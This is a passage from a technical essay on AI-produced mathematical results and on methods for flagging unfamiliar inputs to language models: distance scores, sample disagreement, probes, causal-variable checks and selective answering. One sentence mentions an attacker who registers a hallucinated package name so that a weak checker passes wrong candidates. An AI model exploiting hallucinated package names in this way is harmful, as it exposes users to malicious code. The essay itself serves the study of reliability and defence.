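OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 was far larger, with 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that reported solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of them. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*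 (2026). People had already worked hard on some of the problems. Willison (2026) quotes Jake Boggan, who had spent thousands of hours on one of them, Barnette's conjecture in graph theory.

This is strong evidence that a generator can be useful on problems with no published solution to copy. It is not evidence about evolutionary loops, because the model was prompted only once on most problems, although it may have searched a lot before answering.

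The yield is an average, so it doesn't tell us the proposal mass on any one problem. If the model had a 9 per cent chance of solving each problem, ten independent attempts at each would solve about 60 per cent of them, but if it always solved the same 9 per cent, more attempts would add nothing. The count also combines full solutions with partial progress, and it depends on how OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems. The three withdrawals include only the errors found within a day.

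The yield also doesn't measure how performance changes with distance from the training data, because an unsolved problem may need only a new combination of techniques that appear in thousands of papers. According to Epoch AI's page, written before the October release, even the most impressive AI contributions to mathematics had so far applied known techniques. The release included at least one apparent exception, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the AI proof introduces a completely new construction.

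An expert's judgement that an idea is new is probably the best evidence available from outside OpenAI, but it doesn't measure how far the idea is from the training data. Voigt and colleagues could measure that distance for small arithmetic programs because they had chosen every training example. For OpenAI's model, someone with access to the training data would have to find the closest existing work for each of the 4,000 problems, then compare the success rates of near and distant problems of similar difficulty.

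## Recognising unfamiliar inputs and choosing a response

A running system can rarely compare each input with all its generator's training data, but it can use indirect signs that the input is unfamiliar. The simplest is the probability the model assigns to its output. Others are the distance between the input's internal representation and those of training inputs, disagreement among sampled outputs, and the state of internal variables that drive correct answers. A system with a checker can also track how many candidates pass.

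Most studies grade these signals by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Other studies compare wrong answers with right ones, which is a different test because a model can handle an unfamiliar input well and a familiar one badly.

### Distance from the training inputs

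A network represents each token as a list of numbers. Averaging these lists over a whole text gives a single point, z. The usual warning score is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where μ is the average of the points for the training inputs and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction. If the coordinates vary independently, one can compute the score by squaring each coordinate's difference from its average, dividing by that coordinate's variance, and adding the results.

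Suppose each training input is a point with two coordinates, which both average 0 and have variances of 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are at the same straight-line distance from the average, but the first scores 2²/4 = 1 and the second scores 2²/0.25 = 16. The second point is much more unusual because training inputs vary much less in the second coordinate.

A refinement called relative distance takes an input's distance from the training data and subtracts its distance from a broad sample of web text. If the web texts have an average of (0, 3) and a variance of 4 in both coordinates, an input at (2, 0) is 3.25 from them and one at (0, 2) is 0.25 from them. The relative scores are 1 − 3.25 = −2.25 and 16 − 0.25 = 15.75. A negative score means the input resembles the training data more than it resembles text in general.

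### Summaries and translations in 2022

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested these scores on a model that summarises articles and another that translates English into French. The summariser's fine-tuning data came from BBC News. People rated 100 of its summaries from each of four sources. The table also gives Kendall's τ for each signal, which is the share of pairs of summaries that the signal and the ratings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

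| Source | Rating out of 5 | AUROC, model's probability | AUROC, relative distance | τ with rating, probability | τ with rating, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | 3.5 | – | – | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 3.1 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Reddit stories | 2.3 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Chat dialogues | 1.9 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.31 |

Summary quality fell as the texts became less like BBC articles. The model's own probability was poor at flagging CNN and Daily Mail articles as unfamiliar, where an AUROC below 0.5 means the model tended to be more confident than on BBC articles. As the sources became less familiar, this probability also became a worse guide to quality within each source, while distance became a better one. The τ values are rough because there are only 100 summaries per source.

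Some failures look like fallback answers. The model summarised both an article about a fugitive in a Missouri creek and one about a skull-shaped potato crisp as "All images are copyrighted". A model can give a stock sentence like this a high probability whatever the article is about.

Translation quality mostly followed the same pattern, with legal texts as the exception. On an automatic scale from 0 to 1, translations scored 0.67 for new sentences from the training source and 0.49 for the Koran, but 0.78 for legal texts. The legal texts came from a different collection but shared many words and phrases with the training data, and the distance scores did not flag them.

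The two signals worked better together. Ren and colleagues converted each to a percentile rank and added the ranks. Across all four sources of articles, τ was 0.30 for probability, 0.39 for distance and 0.42 for the sum. For translation, τ was 0.29 for probability alone and 0.36 for the sum. On BBC articles alone, adding distance made no real difference.

A classifier that separated BBC articles from web text was the best detector of unfamiliar text, recognising CNN and Daily Mail articles with an AUROC of 0.99. However, it was not the best predictor of quality, and its τ with the quality ratings was only 0.21.

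### Unfamiliar inputs that the model handles well

Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *RAINPROOF*, examined how refusing the inputs that a detector flags affects a translation system. The score they propose requires only the model's output probabilities. It measures how far the distribution over the next token is from an even spread across the vocabulary at each step, then averages these distances over the sentence. They set the threshold so that about 80 per cent of familiar sentences pass, which requires no unfamiliar examples but means refusing the rest of the familiar ones.

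The score worked well when a translation model received a language closely related to the one it expected, such as Catalan instead of Spanish. Refusing the flagged sentences raised average BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 50.1 to 61.6, but meant refusing 36 per cent of all inputs. When the language was the expected one but the subject was new, such as medicine, BLEU rose only from 46.2 to 48.0.

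Other detectors did worse on new subjects. The Mahalanobis distance removed 63 per cent of the unfamiliar sentences without improving the average for the rest. A detector based on the probability of the most likely token removed better translations than it kept, so BLEU on the remaining unfamiliar sentences fell from 43.3 to 33.4.

Darrin and colleagues also report that the relation between likelihood and quality reverses on unfamiliar inputs, but it reversed on only one of their three quality measures and weakened on the other two. Filtering by likelihood improved overall BLEU slightly more than filtering by their own score, even though likelihood was worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. However, the likelihood filter had the benefit of extra fine-tuning.

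Averaging over tokens can also hide what is unusual about an input. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and another near (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts have one near (−1, 1) and another near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0). The paper's method learns which tokens to weight most heavily instead of averaging them equally.

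When the threshold let 95 per cent of familiar articles pass, the detector also passed 5 per cent of unfamiliar ones, compared with 28 per cent for the best earlier method. For translation, the share of unfamiliar sentences that passed fell only from 77 to 70 per cent, so the detector still missed most of them. These figures are for detectors trained without examples of other text, and adding such examples improves the results.

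It is unclear how well these methods work on large language models. Hofmann and colleagues note that the training data are often secret and so broad that it is hard to say what counts as unfamiliar. Darrin and colleagues tried to detect German inputs to BLOOMZ, a general-purpose model not specifically trained on German. Their simpler score had an AUROC of 0.58, and a version that compared each output with familiar examples reached 0.71.

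### Disagreement among samples

A system that already draws many samples needs little extra computation to measure disagreement among them. One measure, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and computes −Σ s ln s, where s is each group's share of the samples. For 15 samples, the entropy is 0 if all have the same meaning and 0.64 if they split into groups of ten and five.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied wrong answers that a model repeats in all 15 samples. On trivia and science questions, semantic entropy separated ordinary errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, but for consistent errors the AUROCs were 0.36 to 0.54. This follows largely from the definition, because a consistent error has the same low entropy as a confident correct answer. More worryingly, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent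 ones.

Other signals were also worse at detecting consistent errors. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations to separate right answers from wrong ones, scored 0.75 to 0.86 on consistent errors and 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent errors.

Adding a probe on a second model, usually from another family, raised the range for consistent errors to 0.81–0.93. A second model can help because its errors often differ from the first's. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. But errors are not fully independent across models, since models from several companies invent some of the same package names.

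### Variables that drive correct answers

A probe can pick up patterns that accompany correct answers in familiar data but don't help produce them. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, look instead for variables that the model uses to reach its answer. In one task, the model must say whether a price lies between two bounds, so it needs to work out whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one.

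Huang and colleagues' method first locates the part of the activations that holds a variable the model computes on the way to its answer. If copying this part from one run into another changes the second run's answer as a change in the variable should, it is probably the right part. To check the answer to a new input, the method copies the variable's value from that run into runs on several inputs that the model answers correctly. If those runs then give the answers that the value implies, the model has probably computed the variable properly, and its answer to the new input is probably right. They call this counterfactual simulation.

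Counterfactual simulation was tested with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, each with two changes to the prompt, such as typing errors, another language or distracting text. It predicted correctness best in eight of the ten cases, and its average AUROC was 13.84 per cent higher than that of earlier methods. When the currency format changed in the price task, an ordinary probe's score fell from 0.96 to 0.63, while the score for counterfactual simulation fell only from 0.91 to 0.86.

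The method requires researchers to understand beforehand how the model solves the task, and it needs several extra runs for each answer. On MMLU, whose exam questions have little in common beyond their multiple-choice format, it did slightly worse than the model's own probability on familiar prompts (0.79 against 0.81). On an instruction-following task with longer prompts, it scored 0.86, against 0.93 for the model's probability. Because the changes left the underlying task intact, the results do not cover inputs that require a new rule.

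Results on code are weaker. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two open models write programs and judge whether each was correct. The judgments were right 57 to 74 per cent of the time, giving correct and incorrect programs equal weight, so a signal of when to trust them would be useful. When the programming language changed, reading the causal variable beat the best other method by 0.04 for Qwen3-Coder-30B, but had no significant advantage for gpt-oss-20b. No predictor of these judgments transferred reliably between two sets of programming problems.

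Campos and colleagues also tried to predict whether the programs themselves were correct. After a change of language, AUROCs were 0.67 to 0.81 across all programs, but only 0.58 to 0.64 when comparing programs for the same problem. On familiar languages, a probe applied to Qwen3-Coder before it wrote code did as well as one applied to the finished program. The signals therefore mostly identify problems on which the model tends to fail. They can help a system allocate its tests across problems, but they are poorly suited to choosing among candidate programs for the same problem.

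### A fall in the acceptance rate

The checker provides a more direct signal. The invented generator has a p of 0.05 on familiar inputs and 0.0005 on unfamiliar ones. If its checker wrongly accepts 1 per cent of samples, about 6 per cent of samples pass on a familiar input and 1.05 per cent on an unfamiliar one. The chance that none of 59 samples passes is then about 3 per cent on a familiar input and 54 per cent on an unfamiliar one, so a batch with no passes is good evidence that p is low. The system can't tell from this whether the input is unfamiliar or merely hard, but it needs a larger search either way.

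This signal fails when wrong candidates pass. If over-specific candidates raised the false acceptance rate on the unfamiliar input to 5.95 per cent, the total acceptance rate would still be 6 per cent and the system would not detect the problem, although fewer than 1 per cent of the accepted candidates would be right. An attacker who registers an invented package name causes the same failure.

### Answering only some inputs

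Selective generation means answering an input only if its warning score is below a threshold. Varying the threshold gives a curve that plots the error rate among the answers against the share of inputs answered. Suppose a generator would get four of ten inputs wrong, and a warning score ranks the ten from safest to riskiest, with those four in 5th, 8th, 9th and 10th place. Answering everything gives an error rate of 40 per cent, answering the seven safest gives 14 per cent, and answering the four safest gives zero. With a useless score, the error rate stays near 40 per cent however few inputs the system answers.

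Consistent errors raise the error rate at the safe end of this curve. If one of the four wrong answers ranked first instead of fifth, one of the four answers ranked safest would be wrong.

Ren and colleagues plotted a version of this curve, with average quality against the share of inputs refused. Combining probability and distance gave the highest quality at almost every refusal rate. With this combination, the system refused Reddit stories and chat dialogues first, and nearly all the news articles remained until it had refused about 30 per cent of inputs. Such a curve depends on the mix of inputs. A system that received only BBC articles would gain little from refusing those with high distance scores, because distance hardly tracked quality among them.

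### Choosing a response

These studies tested at most one response, refusal. A generator with a checker has more options, and the best one depends on how often the checker accepts wrong candidates. The table is based on the arithmetic of sampling and on results from separate systems, not on a direct comparison of the responses.

| Signal | Reliable checker | Weak checker |
|---|---|---|
| Low probability or large distance | Search as usual and watch the acceptance rate | Get new test data or ask a person; otherwise abstain |
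| Few or no candidates pass | Sample more, then add enumeration; retrain if similar inputs keep coming | Do the same, but test any accepted candidate on new data |
| Samples disagree | Check them all | Ask a person about a case on which they differ |
| Internal variable missing or unclear | Sample more or use another method | Ask a person or abstain |
| No warning | Accept what passes | Compare with a different model and audit at random |

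A system with a reliable checker need not refuse an input just because it is unfamiliar. The number of failed samples can help it decide when to stop. If 300 independent samples have all failed, the chance p that any one sample is correct is probably below 1 per cent, and the system may need many hundreds more. Alternating between sampling from the generator and enumerating candidates is then worthwhile, provided that a correct candidate could be short.

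Retraining needs a few solved problems to start from, so it suits a steady stream of similar inputs better than a single hard one.

When the checker is weak, new information helps more than new candidates, because extra samples do not make the accepted ones more reliable. If t × t and 5t − 6 both fit the user's two pairs, the system can distinguish them by asking for the output for 4. If nobody can answer and no new data are available, the system should abstain whenever the chance of being right is too low to justify the harm a mistake could do.

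Fluent, consistent errors may trigger none of these signals, so some answers should be checked even when no signal flags them. If 5 per cent of a system's answers are wrong, a person who checks 59 of them at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error.
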